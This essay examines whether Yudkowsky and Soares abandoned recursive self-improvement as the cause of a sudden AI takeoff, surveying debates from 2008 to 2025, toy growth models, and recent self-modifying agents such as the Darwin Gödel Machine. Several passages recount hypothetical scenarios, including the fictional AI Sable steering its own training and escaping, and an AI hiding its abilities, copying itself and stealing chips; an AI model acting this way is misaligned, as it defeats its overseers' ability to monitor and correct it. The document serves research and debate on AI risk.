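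An experiment from November 2026 gave a model more autonomy, but its gains could not accumulate because every session began again from the original weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, practice problems with graded answers, and up to 20 chances per session to test an edit. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The model thus generated changes and selected among them, with the help of an answer key. Three smaller versions made no edit or damaged themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

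Continual learning would also need good data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that developers now get much of their best data from human experts, who can't supply data better than their own work. Above human level, AI would have to produce better data from scratch. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning already produces some superhuman data and a model can improve its own examples by thinking for longer.

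The parts of autonomous learning are therefore appearing separately and in weak forms. If developers continue to add them to language models one at a time, partly autonomous learners will appear before fully autonomous ones. The sudden version of Byrnes's forecast depends on a different algorithm that brings the parts together at once.

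## Whether the 2022 account dropped the self-improvement premise

Soares set recursive self-improvement aside in a footnote to his 2022 post on the sharp left turn. He and Yudkowsky had already discussed this change in public, but mostly in chat transcripts and replies to critics. Someone who had read only the footnote and Yudkowsky's 2008 posts might therefore think MIRI had changed its account of what causes the jump without saying so.

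Yudkowsky had also used the self-improvement premise for three purposes: to predict what would happen first, to explain how AI could get far beyond human ability, and to argue that building it was dangerous. He and Soares could drop the premise for one purpose and keep it for the others, so each has to be judged separately.

### 2008: the biggest factor among several

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky called self-improvement the biggest and sharpest break with the past, but "nowhere near being the only such factor". Another factor he gave was already close to Soares's account. Humans broke with everything before them, although they share most of their DNA with chimpanzees and nobody had rewritten a human brain. He took this as a slight hint of a threshold in general intelligence itself, "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

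He then qualified the hint. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated long enough ago for many adaptations to build up, so the human advantage might be the sum of many small changes. But human and chimpanzee brains have similar anatomy, and human tools became much more sophisticated quite suddenly, a few tens of thousands of years ago.

He pointed out that the image of the gear is also misleading. A clock stops if you take out one gear, but each of our ancestors had a working brain, so whatever came last must have improved something that already worked. He suggested that the brain might have become able to model or control itself. Or people might have become more curious, and so put the brainpower they already had to new uses. In that case, AI developers shouldn't expect a jump at the same point, though their systems might be more effective early on than human prehistory would suggest.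 He acknowledged that the whole comparison might not apply to AI that programmers build.

Yudkowsky also thought a jump could come from existing computers. A processor in 2008 ran at about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, about twenty million times slower. He suspected nobody yet knew how to use that speed for thinking. If someone learned how, high-grade thought might suddenly run at computer speed without any self-improvement.

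In 2008, Yudkowsky mainly expected self-improvement to cause the sudden jump in capability. He also mentioned a generality threshold but said he wouldn't rely on it. Soares later relied on it heavily, which was a large change of emphasis, though the idea wasn't new.

### 2017: Go without self-improvement

AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of games against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a 2017 MIRI post, Yudkowsky wrote that most of his argument for FOOM in his debate with Hanson had been about self-improvement. Yet in two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far above human level, because researchers had improved and simplified the design. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

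Yudkowsky repeated the point that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a response to the AI researcher's argument against an intelligence explosion. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "only one input" into the question of how fast capability can grow, and that Go programs had improved very quickly without anything he would call a seed AI.

He didn't present this as a retreat. In the October post he said that his argument hadn't needed the Go result, and that the debate had begun to settle in his favour before it reached "what I saw as the good parts". By these he meant self-improvement and the leap in generality from other primates to humans. He granted that AlphaGo clearly wasn't general.

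The Go result supports less than he concluded from it. The three days were a single training run of a finished design, which human engineers had spent the previous two years developing. No program redesigned itself in either period, so Go shows that a machine can surpass people in one field without self-improvement. But it doesn't show what could produce such gains in many fields at once, which both accounts of a sudden jump have to explain. Two years is also much longer than the hours or weeks that people usually associate with FOOM.

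### 2021: tricks that turned out not to be necessary

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from an invited group in a private chat. MIRI published the chat on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). One participant doubted that systems like GPT would lead easily to quick self-improvement, and asked how likely a hard takeoff was.

Yudkowsky replied that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own position in their debate. He was surprised by how little complexity a design needed before it began to generalize, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine developers scaling a system to "interesting human+ levels" without self-improvement "or other of the old tricks that I thought would be necessary".

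This is the clearest admission in the record, because Yudkowsky says outright that he had thought the tricks necessary. The change in his view also made the jump he forecast less sudden. If scaling alone can take a system past human level, AI could stay short of superintelligence for a while before any FOOM begins. Yudkowsky said this now seemed more plausible, though he wasn't sure it would help anyone. In 2008 he had ruled out a system that programmers push past the smartest humans and that keeps improving smoothly without understanding its own workings. By 2021 he had moved some way towards accepting that possibility.

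However, he kept the self-improvement loop. An AI significantly past human intelligence in all respects "would obviously tend to FOOM", he wrote, and he suspected that he would do the same if he could back up, branch and edit his own mind. He could imagine exceptions, such as a superhuman protein designer that had no wish to improve itself and hadn't thought much about human psychology. Another participant thought an AI might look over its own code and find only marginal improvements, since current learning algorithms might already be close to the best possible.

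Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the subject in writing with Yudkowsky the same month. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too much on one powerful abstraction, optimization applied to itself, and had given too little weight to how messy real progress would be. Yudkowsky instead blamed his focus on the most interesting way for AI to improve, which was also his best reply to Hanson. It had led him to miss that Hanson could be wrong for a more boring reason. He said that in 2008 few people thought you could make progress on a problem by using ten thousand AI chips.

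He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. He said his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject.

Ngo replied that a forecast of this kind has an unstated premise that nothing else will get there first or make the argument much less relevant. If that premise is false, the argument fails as a forecast even if it is correct about its own subject. Yudkowsky answered "Sure", and added that people should learn to say such premises out loud. He thus accepted that his forecast had left something out, but still thought his reasoning about self-improvement was sound. The distinction is fair, because a forecast can be right about what one cause would do and still mislead people if another cause acts first.

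Another of his replies to Ngo is harder to accept. Yudkowsky said he was "always" claiming that once AI had got far enough, self-improvement would take it much further, and never that self-improvement was how AI would reach human-level generality. The 2008 posts only partly support this. He did expect the main break at about the point where an AI could do AI theory as well as people. But at the end of *Hard Takeoff* he listed "primitive AI fooms to sophisticated AI" as a major possible scenario, and in another post from the same week, self-improvement started in a mind duller than its programmers. In those scenarios, self-improvement carries the AI to human-level generality.

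Yudkowsky explained his revised view most clearly in an exchange of comments that month with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. He was confident that an AI that becomes capable enough can go on to reach superintelligence. He also thought that before this happened, performance might sometimes rise a great deal just because developers used more chips or trained for longer.

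The two men settled on the terms "slide", "edge" and "fall". More computing power moves a system down the slide. Yudkowsky's model didn't predict how fast it would move, but a system that went far enough would go over the edge and fall, which is the old FOOM. He was confident only that a system well above von Neumann's level would be past the edge. People noticeably less able than von Neumann might also go over it if they could edit and copy themselves. An AI built from separate parts that it could test one at a time might start to fall while it was still in some sense less intelligent than a human.

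Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 mostly about the jump that self-improvement would cause, while Soares's sharp left turn is a claim that capability would rise steeply at some point before self-improvement begins. If that steep rise came just before self-improvement, observers would see a single jump and might be unable to tell which cause produced it.

### June 2022: was it only a conservative argument?

Soares heard Ngo's criticism twice more in the following year from people at other organizations. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, published three days before the sharp left turn post, Soares and Bensinger replied that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the old argument.

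They wrote that around 2008 most people either ignored the subject or thought that machines couldn't get far beyond human ability. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, to continue at its old pace even after AI joined the research. Hanson thought the power lay in human culture, which no single AI could outstrip. Against these opponents, self-improvement was a "super conservative argument". To show that AI can leave people far behind, it is enough to describe one way it could happen, without predicting that it will happen that way.

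The 2008 posts support this to a degree. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky offered a T-shirt slogan to the effect that Moore's law would be very unlikely to stay exponential once the improving computers were doing the research. That fits Kurzweil's position exactly. But in the same post he introduced the break at AI theory as "the main thing I'll venture into actually expecting", so he was predicting that AI would take this route as well as describing it.

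Christiano made a similar complaint in the comments. Self-improvement didn't seem to him to be "a cheap lower bound argument", because Soares and Yudkowsky seemed sure that ordinary, boring progress wouldn't last through the critical period. An argument that AI can eventually become very capable can't support that belief, which is about how AI will get there.

Soares and Bensinger conceded that Yudkowsky probably had seed AI as a "top guess" before deep learning took off. They think the reasoning was sensible in 2003, when neither deep learning nor anything else worked well. It seemed that researchers would have to understand intelligence to make progress, and that anyone who understood it could build a seed AI. Instead, people found cruder methods that produced a lot of intelligence without much understanding.

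They wrote that the "big update over the last decade" was that people might stumble into an AI capable of drastic things "before it does much self-improvement". An AI with a messy enough mind might learn to build deadly nanotechnology before it learned to improve itself. They also accepted that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning would go, and credited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, with seeing it earlier. At a conference in January 2015, Soares still put the chance that deep learning would go all the way to AGI at 10 to 40 percent.

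Yet they thought the update did not weaken the self-improvement argument, and called it "vindicated in its conservatism" by AlphaZero. This is an overstatement, because AlphaZero confirmed only that machines can far surpass people at board games. The argument also concerned whether a machine could do so at everything, and in 2022 nobody had built such a machine.

A reviewer of the post on LessWrong objected that it misrepresented the past. The reviewer wrote that MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a seed AI, not merely used the idea to win arguments. The reviewer cited the institute's website from about 2006 and a live debate with Hanson in which Yudkowsky jokingly called his organization the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the debate took place at the trading firm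 Jane Street Capital in June 2011, more than two years after the original exchange.

The objection is strong, since an organization has little reason to plan to build something it mentions only to make a point. Soares also admits that he "wasn't here in that era", having joined the field in 2013 or 2014. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the post grants that seed AI was Yudkowsky's leading guess. The reviewer adds that self-improvement was also MIRI's own plan, which makes the later change bigger than Soares and Bensinger suggest.

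Soares gave the fullest account of his own position in a reply to Christiano. He said that what matters is the lowest of several thresholds: the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't, the one at which a particular mind can improve itself recursively, and perhaps others that nobody can foresee. As a formula,

jump level = min(generality threshold, self-improvement threshold, unknown thresholds).

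Suppose the generality threshold lies at 100 on some scale of ability. A small, clean program might be able to improve itself from 80 upward, so self-improvement would start before generality. A huge, opaque network might need to reach 140 before it could understand itself, so generality would come first. Soares thought developers were not heading towards the clean kind. He still guessed that some self-modification would probably be involved, but would not be much surprised if it played no important role.

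He then wrote that he or Yudkowsky had probably been "conflating" self-improvement thresholds with other critical thresholds in the past, and ended with "Oops, sorry". This was a concession, though only people who read well into the comments would have found it. The formula also makes the forecast harder to refute, because it allows several possible thresholds and evidence against one leaves the others standing. Each threshold therefore needs its own evidence, and in 2008 the one Yudkowsky had argued for in detail was self-improvement.

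### 2025: whether the danger depends on a jump

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers in which they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Clara Collier objected in her review for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible* (2025), that their case depends on a fast takeoff, but that they give it two sentences in the introduction and do not defend it.

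Her reasoning starts from their claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". She thinks this holds only if the first superintelligence differs so much from earlier systems that studying them can't prepare anyone for it. If AI improves continuously, even fast, she thinks people will have more than one try. She added that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and she disagreed.

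In the first published version of the review, Collier said that the missing premise was an intelligence explosion, and that everything else in the book rested on it. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, disputed this in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He said Yudkowsky does think an explosion is at least somewhat likely. But he said the AI takeover story "deliberately" features AIs that can't improve themselves much until after people have lost control, to show that the book's core argument doesn't need an explosion.

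Harms also distinguished having one shot from having no relevant experience. If astronomers find an asteroid heading for Earth and there is time for only one mission, everything engineers already know about spacecraft still helps, but they get one try because failure would kill everyone. Similarly, he argued, people can learn a lot from weaker AIs, but none of those AIs could have taken over the world, so the first one that can will still be the first real test.

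Collier replied in the comments that earlier drafts had tried to distinguish between FOOM, an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and discontinuity, but that she then "went with the most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate". She kept a weaker claim, that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. Her evidence was the book's takeover story, in which a company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours. Overnight, Sable realizes it wants new skills, finds it can get them by influencing how its own weights change, and works out a plan to escape.

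One commenter answered that current models already express a wish for new skills, and that Sable's advantages came from three technical advances by human engineers, no bigger than those between some recent generations of ChatGPT. But the same commenter agreed that Sable does something new when it succeeds in deliberately steering its own training. So even the story that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote without an intelligence explosion includes some self-modification. Sable uses it in a small way to escape, but holds back from the full self-improvement loop because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem, and a smarter successor might not want what Sable wants.

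Another commenter agreed with Collier that the story includes a sudden jump that breaks the company's monitoring tools, but thought the jump wasn't essential. An update could just as easily break the tools by changing how the AI thinks, without changing its ability.

In an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat both rapid self-improvement and thresholds as unnecessary to their argument. They call rapid self-improvement "decently likely", but write that "thresholds don't matter all that much, in the end", because their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Thresholds matter to them mainly as a reason to act early. Hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon, they write, and two days to complete the journey, so anyone who waited for the halfway point would have had almost no time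 left.

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics who remained unsatisfied, argued in the same comments that without a FOOM there may be no single moment at which humanity has to get it right. He compared AI to genetic engineering that makes each generation of people a little more capable. After enough generations they would outdo ordinary humans at everything, but nobody could point to the first superhuman who took over. He argued that each AI release could likewise fail in small ways, and developers would fix the problems in the next one. Another participant replied that the argument is about the first try at which failure means losing control, whatever the AI's capability level. Barnett's answer amounts to denying that such a moment will arrive.

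The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in a passage that a participant quoted there. Even in the fast forecasts he takes seriously, getting from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence takes months or years, and he thinks that gives people a chance to use each generation of AI to help align the next. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought that Yudkowsky and Soares really do imagine a single AI that "wakes up" too fast for anyone to notice. He said he didn't understand why, and referred his readers to the essay on the sharp left turn. Alexander, at least, treated Soares's newer account as the reason they expect a sudden jump, a role that self-improvement used to have.

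Collier's revised objection seems right that doom is not certain, but wrong about the danger. A slowly improving AI could still become able to take over while people misjudged it, and Collier said she would agree that there's an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. But the book's title says everyone will die, and she could see no argument for that without a discontinuity. Harms agreed that the book does not show that doom is certain, and hoped it would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous.

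### What changed, and who said so

| Use of the self-improvement premise | In 2008 | By 2025 | Where Yudkowsky or Soares announced the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of what comes first | The most important expected cause of a break | One possibility; scaling may get there first | Yudkowsky's chat and his conversation with Ngo (both 2021); the post by Soares and Bensinger (2022) |
| Route to the greatest heights | The main route | Still expected | They had no change to announce |
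| Premise of the argument for danger | Central to the fear that one AI would pull far ahead | Optional | Partly in the 2022 post, fully in the 2025 supplement |

Yudkowsky and Soares dropped self-improvement from their forecast, and they said so. Soares and Bensinger acknowledged the change in a post published in June 2022, the same week as the sharp left turn post. It would be fairer to criticize where and how they said it than to accuse Soares of dropping the premise silently. On self-improvement, Soares says in the sharp left turn post only that it isn't what he means, and readers have to look elsewhere to learn that Yudkowsky had once thought it necessary.

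Yudkowsky and Soares never dropped the view that AI would reach its highest level of capability through self-improvement. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that a sufficiently smart AI would FOOM if people lost control of it, and that this remained "extremely relevant" to what people would have to do to survive. Soares and Bensinger called the argument solid in 2022, and Harms reported in 2025 that Yudkowsky still thought an explosion somewhat likely. Soares later told Christiano that self-improvement might not matter until after the period of greatest danger, but this is a claim about timing and is consistent with the claim that an AI can improve itself enormously once it is able to.

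The largest change was to the argument for danger, and it is the change Yudkowsky and Soares explained least. In the debate with Hanson, the danger came from one project pulling far ahead, which Yudkowsky expected mainly because of the self-improvement loop. In the 2025 supplement, the argument does not depend on the loop or any other threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares don't present this as a revision, and Harms, who learned from the book that the core argument does not require FOOM, treats it as a clarification. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, complained that people on MIRI's side of these debates keep switching between saying something is true and saying it would be true even if AI improved gradually.

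If the danger doesn't depend on a jump, evidence of gradual progress can't refute the warning, but the warning is also no reason to expect a jump. The reason to expect sudden improvement has to come from Soares's 2022 account and its comparison with human evolution.

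## What a jump in generality leaves unexplained without self-improvement

If Soares is right, a system would suddenly become much better at many things when it crosses a generality threshold. But it crosses the threshold only once, so this gives no reason to expect it to keep improving faster than before. A self-improvement feedback loop explains continued growth, though it may start so slowly that nobody notices. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* therefore treats self-improvement and a discontinuity in capability as separate reasons to expect a sudden takeoff. In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, the loop was the main cause of the takeoff. Anyone who expects a jump without the loop has to explain how large the jump would be, why it would be quick, and what would happen afterwards.

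### A step compared with a loop

The numbers in this example are invented. Three AI systems start at the same time. The first follows ordinary progress, which doubles capability every year. The second gets a single tenfold boost at the start and then follows the same trend. The third gets no boost, but its doublings become shorter. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before. Its first n doublings therefore take

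1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1) = 10 × (1 − 0.9^n) years.

| Years | Ordinary progress | One tenfold step | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 320 | 96 |
| 7 | 128 | 1,280 | about 2,750 |
| 9 | 512 | 5,120 | about 3.8 million |

A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, so the step puts its system 3.3 years ahead of ordinary progress, and that lead stays constant. After three years, the self-improving system is less than five months ahead of ordinary progress. It overtakes the stepped system after about 6.4 years, and at ten years the formula gives no finite value. A real system would reach some limit before then.

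A step and a loop also differ in whether a late rival can catch up. Suppose a competitor makes the same discovery a year after the leader. With a step, the competitor catches up completely, so the leader's advantage lasts only until someone copies the discovery. With a loop, the competitor starts the same curve a year behind, and the leader is about three times as capable as the competitor after five years and nearly a hundred times as capable after nine. That is why proponents of the older account expected one project to pull away from everyone else.

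The faster AI is already improving by ordinary means, the larger a leap has to be to count as much of a discontinuity. If capability doubled every four months instead of every year, a tenfold gain would equal only 1.1 years of progress.

### What could keep the system improving

Progress after the jump depends on who produces the next gain. If people produce it at their usual pace, progress continues at its old rate from a level ten times higher. If the system produces it, and a better system would produce it sooner, then the self-improvement loop has returned, even if the system never edits its own code.

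The quickest way to get more out of a system is to run more copies of it. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) reports that they think a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity partly because it could replicate itself in minutes. Ten copies can do up to ten times as much work, but no copy is smarter than the original. Copying therefore adds another step, whose size depends on how many chips are available. If the copies do AI research, or earn money to rent chips for more copies, each round helps bring about the next, which is self-improvement in the broad sense that Yudkowsky used in 2013.

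Faster hardware is similar. The chip industry's normal progress speeds up every program, and the old trend already includes it. An AI that designed better chips for itself would create a feedback loop, but each round would take at least as long as manufacturing a new chip.

More training compute would make the system itself more capable. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's. AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion weights in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. At that pace, a model becomes three or four times as large in seven to nine months. The comparison shows how quickly developers can increase a model's size, but not how much capability that would add, because weights are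 not neurons.

The old trend already includes growth in compute, so extra compute would make progress faster than before only if people started to buy it faster, for instance because the jump in generality impressed them. In the 2021 chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky mentions an exciting result that leads a board to invest $100 million in scaling up an AI. Success could then attract investment that leads to more success. People would still do the research in this feedback loop, so it wouldn't be self-improvement unless the AI took over that work.

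Training compute can also be the main driver of takeoff without a sudden jump in capability. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy assumes that some very large amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson forecasts that significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year of AI being able to do every job.

The last candidate is a second threshold. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that human history had contained a threshold for something like communication or culture, and that people should expect "some weird thresholds" in the history of AI too. The supplement suggests a few, such as long-term memory and continuous learning, and says there could be a dozen.

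Crossing several thresholds would produce a series of jumps. To keep up with the loop in the table, a system on the ordinary trend would need tenfold jumps at about 6.4, 7.8, 8.6 and 9.0 years. There is no reason to expect unrelated discoveries to come at shrinking intervals like these. They would if each made the next easier to find, but then the discoveries would form a feedback loop. Bensinger's argument that one discovery often leads to several others involves such a loop, although the loop is in scientific knowledge and the system's design can stay the same.

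People kept improving after their own jump by passing on knowledge, without redesigning their brains. The LessWrong reference page on recursive self-improvement calls this self-improvement that isn't recursive. It predicts that such progress would eventually stop, because a new discovery would require more knowledge than anyone could gain in a lifetime. That limit would be weaker for an AI, which doesn't die of old age and can give a copy everything it has learned. Accumulated knowledge is therefore the best candidate for growth that needs neither a redesign nor a lucky series of thresholds. Accumulating it would still take time, especially where the next piece of knowledge depends on an experiment.

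### Where the size and suddenness come from

In the older account, the jump would be large because the self-improvement loop would run until something stopped it, and sudden because each round would be shorter than the last. Soares instead bases both expectations on the precedent of human evolution.

The comparison with chimpanzees is decent evidence that small changes can have large effects, but it gives no figure for AI because nobody knows which change mattered. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that it may have been communication, abstract thought or a mixture of many things. They also grant that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the beginning. "Quickly" in evolution can also mean hundreds of thousands of years. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AI that is weak enough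 to study safely and AI that is too powerful to stop. He suspects they are assuming a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives an example of a gradual change with a steep effect. It cites experiments by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as people copy skills more accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through 1/(1 − p) learners on average before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 learners at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. A species whose accuracy rose steadily would seem to acquire culture suddenly. But anyone who had measured the error rate could have predicted the change, and if accuracy took a century to rise from 95 to 99 percent, the gain in culture would take a century too.

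*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues for the stronger claim that general intelligence is either present or absent, using probability theory as well as Turing-completeness. A few simple requirements determine the rules of probability, and a system that breaks those rules reasons badly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain and a 60 percent chance of no rain. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, and lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

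The example supports Soares's idea that good reasoning has a simple structure, but it is evidence against a sharp threshold. Someone who puts the chances at 51 and 50 percent also breaks the rules but loses only a cent, so a reasoner can approach the rules gradually even though they are exact. A commenter on the same post doubted that AI has any all-or-nothing property of intelligence left to gain, and noted that even very simple systems are Turing-complete.

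A capability can be general without arriving suddenly. Learning to read helps a child in almost every school subject, but it takes years. Yudkowsky's own description of the AI of 2021 also suggests that generality comes in degrees. He called GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, general in a "weirdly shallow" way. He considered them less intelligent than a chimpanzee, but better than one at a wide variety of text problems or Atari games. If shallow generality can arrive first and spread over many tasks, the case for a sudden jump depends on the further claim that deep generality will arrive all at once. Clara Collier isn't convinced by the related assumption that superhuman technical skill and superhuman long-term planning will come from the same process at the same time.

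Without the self-improvement loop, the best explanation for the size of a jump is an idea that comes late, when there is already a lot of compute. The effect of the delay depends on whether compute and insight are complements or substitutes, a question raised in the essay on the takeoffs debate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that performance equals compute raised to the power 0.3, and that a new idea raises the exponent to 0.5. With 100 units of compute, the idea raises performance from about 4 to 10, a factor of 2.5. With 10,000 units, it raises performance from about 16 to 100, a factor of more than six. Here compute and insight are complements. If they are substitutes, and the idea only saves 50 units of compute, it matters a good deal at 100 units and hardly at all at 10,000. The essay leans towards complements for present-day AI, with great uncertainty.

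This explanation works only if researchers overlook the idea for a long time. The essay says this happened before, when the field dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. Researchers also understand little of what training does inside a network, so they may not notice what is missing. The essay gives only 30 percent confidence that people will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. AI Impacts researchers, however, point out that large discontinuities are very rare in technology as a whole. They have seen no argument that convinces them AI is more likely to have one, though they regard the question as open. The essay replies that AI depends directly on compute, which gets exponentially cheaper, while most technologies don't depend directly on such a resource, so it would be fairer to compare AI with fields that rely on DNA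 sequencing.

### Generality first, then the loop

Both accounts could be right if a system first becomes general, then becomes good at AI research because it is good at most things, and then starts to improve itself. Soares allowed for this possibility in 2022. Soares and Bensinger wrote that people might turn "the first general reasoners to their own architecture and get a big boost", and that there was "still a decent chance" that self-improvement would play an important early role.

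A full explanation needs both the threshold, to explain why an AI would become good enough at AI research to avoid stalling as EURISKO did, and the loop, to explain why it would keep improving afterward.

A small loop of self-improvement could also lead to the threshold of generality, and crossing it could lead to a larger loop. In a scenario that Yudkowsky sketched for Christiano, an AI that has been helping with a laboratory's experiments starts to work on itself and gets better at rebuilding AI. Its excited owners give it ten times as much computing time, and it builds a deeply general successor. The successor hides its abilities, copies itself elsewhere on the Internet, steals more chips and reaches superintelligence. Yudkowsky offered this only as a possibility that nobody had ruled out. In the book's story about Sable, the full loop comes much later, after the AI has escaped and started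 a pandemic.

Suppose that, in the toy model, the tenfold step carries a system 3.3 doublings along the loop in the table. Its next doubling then takes about 0.7 years, and the time until the curve diverges falls from ten years to about seven. If each doubling took half as long as the last, the same step would cut the remaining time from two years to about ten weeks. A step therefore speeds up a strong loop far more than a weak one. The step would have to be almost four-millionfold to bring the loop in the table within a year of diverging.

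The objections to the self-improvement loop therefore still apply. Starting ten times higher doesn't change how fast new ideas get harder to find, or how long a training run takes. If AI takes over AI research piece by piece, as Christiano expects, a slow loop will already be running before any threshold is reached, and the trend will already include its effects. The doubts about the threshold also apply to the combined account, because it begins with a jump only if the system becomes general abruptly.

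A self-improvement loop that dies out could still matter. A commenter on *Is "Recursive Self-Improvement" Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?* asks how far beyond human level an AI could get with quick improvements before it used up the world's available compute. Over a short period, the commenter argues, many one-off fixes can do as much as a fundamental advance. Twenty improvements of 30 percent each, for example, multiply to a gain of about 190 times. After that, progress would slow to the pace at which people or machines could build more computers, unless the system had found a much faster way to build them.

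## Evidence from AI systems that help to improve AI

Early self-improving programs such as EURISKO stalled, but they were far less capable than their makers. Since 2025, researchers have built more capable agents that rewrite their own code and, in a few experiments, edit the weights of neural networks. AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" to distinguish getting better at a task from getting better at finding improvements. A system makes a recursive gain if the successor it helps to build can find the next improvement of similar size with less work, or a bigger improvement with the same resources. Suppose an agent uses 100 hours of computing time to find a change that raises its score by five points. If its successor can find another five points in 60 hours, that is a recursive gain.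 If the successor needs 100 hours or more, the system has become better at its task but no better at improving itself. By this definition, recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from each system to the next.

### Agents that rewrite their own program

The best-documented example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

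1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants so far.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The modified agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and the most promising agents attempt a larger set.
4. The archive keeps every agent that still runs and can still edit code, including the poor scorers.

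The original agent could do little besides run commands and view or replace whole files. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a single phrase. They also made several attempts at a task and had a second model choose the best.

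Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never worked on their successors. Its scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The two versions used the same underlying model and differed in which agents made the modifications, so comparing them is close to a direct test of recursive gain. The result suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents.

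Picking the best of many agents by test score favours lucky ones, so the gain may be smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried the winning agents on benchmarks they had not evolved on. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain, scoring 24.5 percent on SWE-bench against the original's 20 percent.

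The system could change only its program. The weights of its model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, and people had fixed the rules for choosing agents. A single run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the system would have kept improving in a longer one. Another of their tests shows how much the program and the model depend on each other. A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 19 percent of the tasks in the original program, no more than the old model had, and 59.5 percent in the evolved program.

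The loop also rests on the assumption that better programmers are better at modifying themselves. That is plausible when the task is programming, but an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor meant for any kind of task. It combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the modifications into one program, so the procedure for making improvements can also be modified.

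Even among coding agents, a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent will have good descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's value from the performance of all its descendants. An agent that solves 35 percent of the tasks but whose descendants reach 50 percent would rank above one that solves 40 percent and whose descendants stay at 40 percent.

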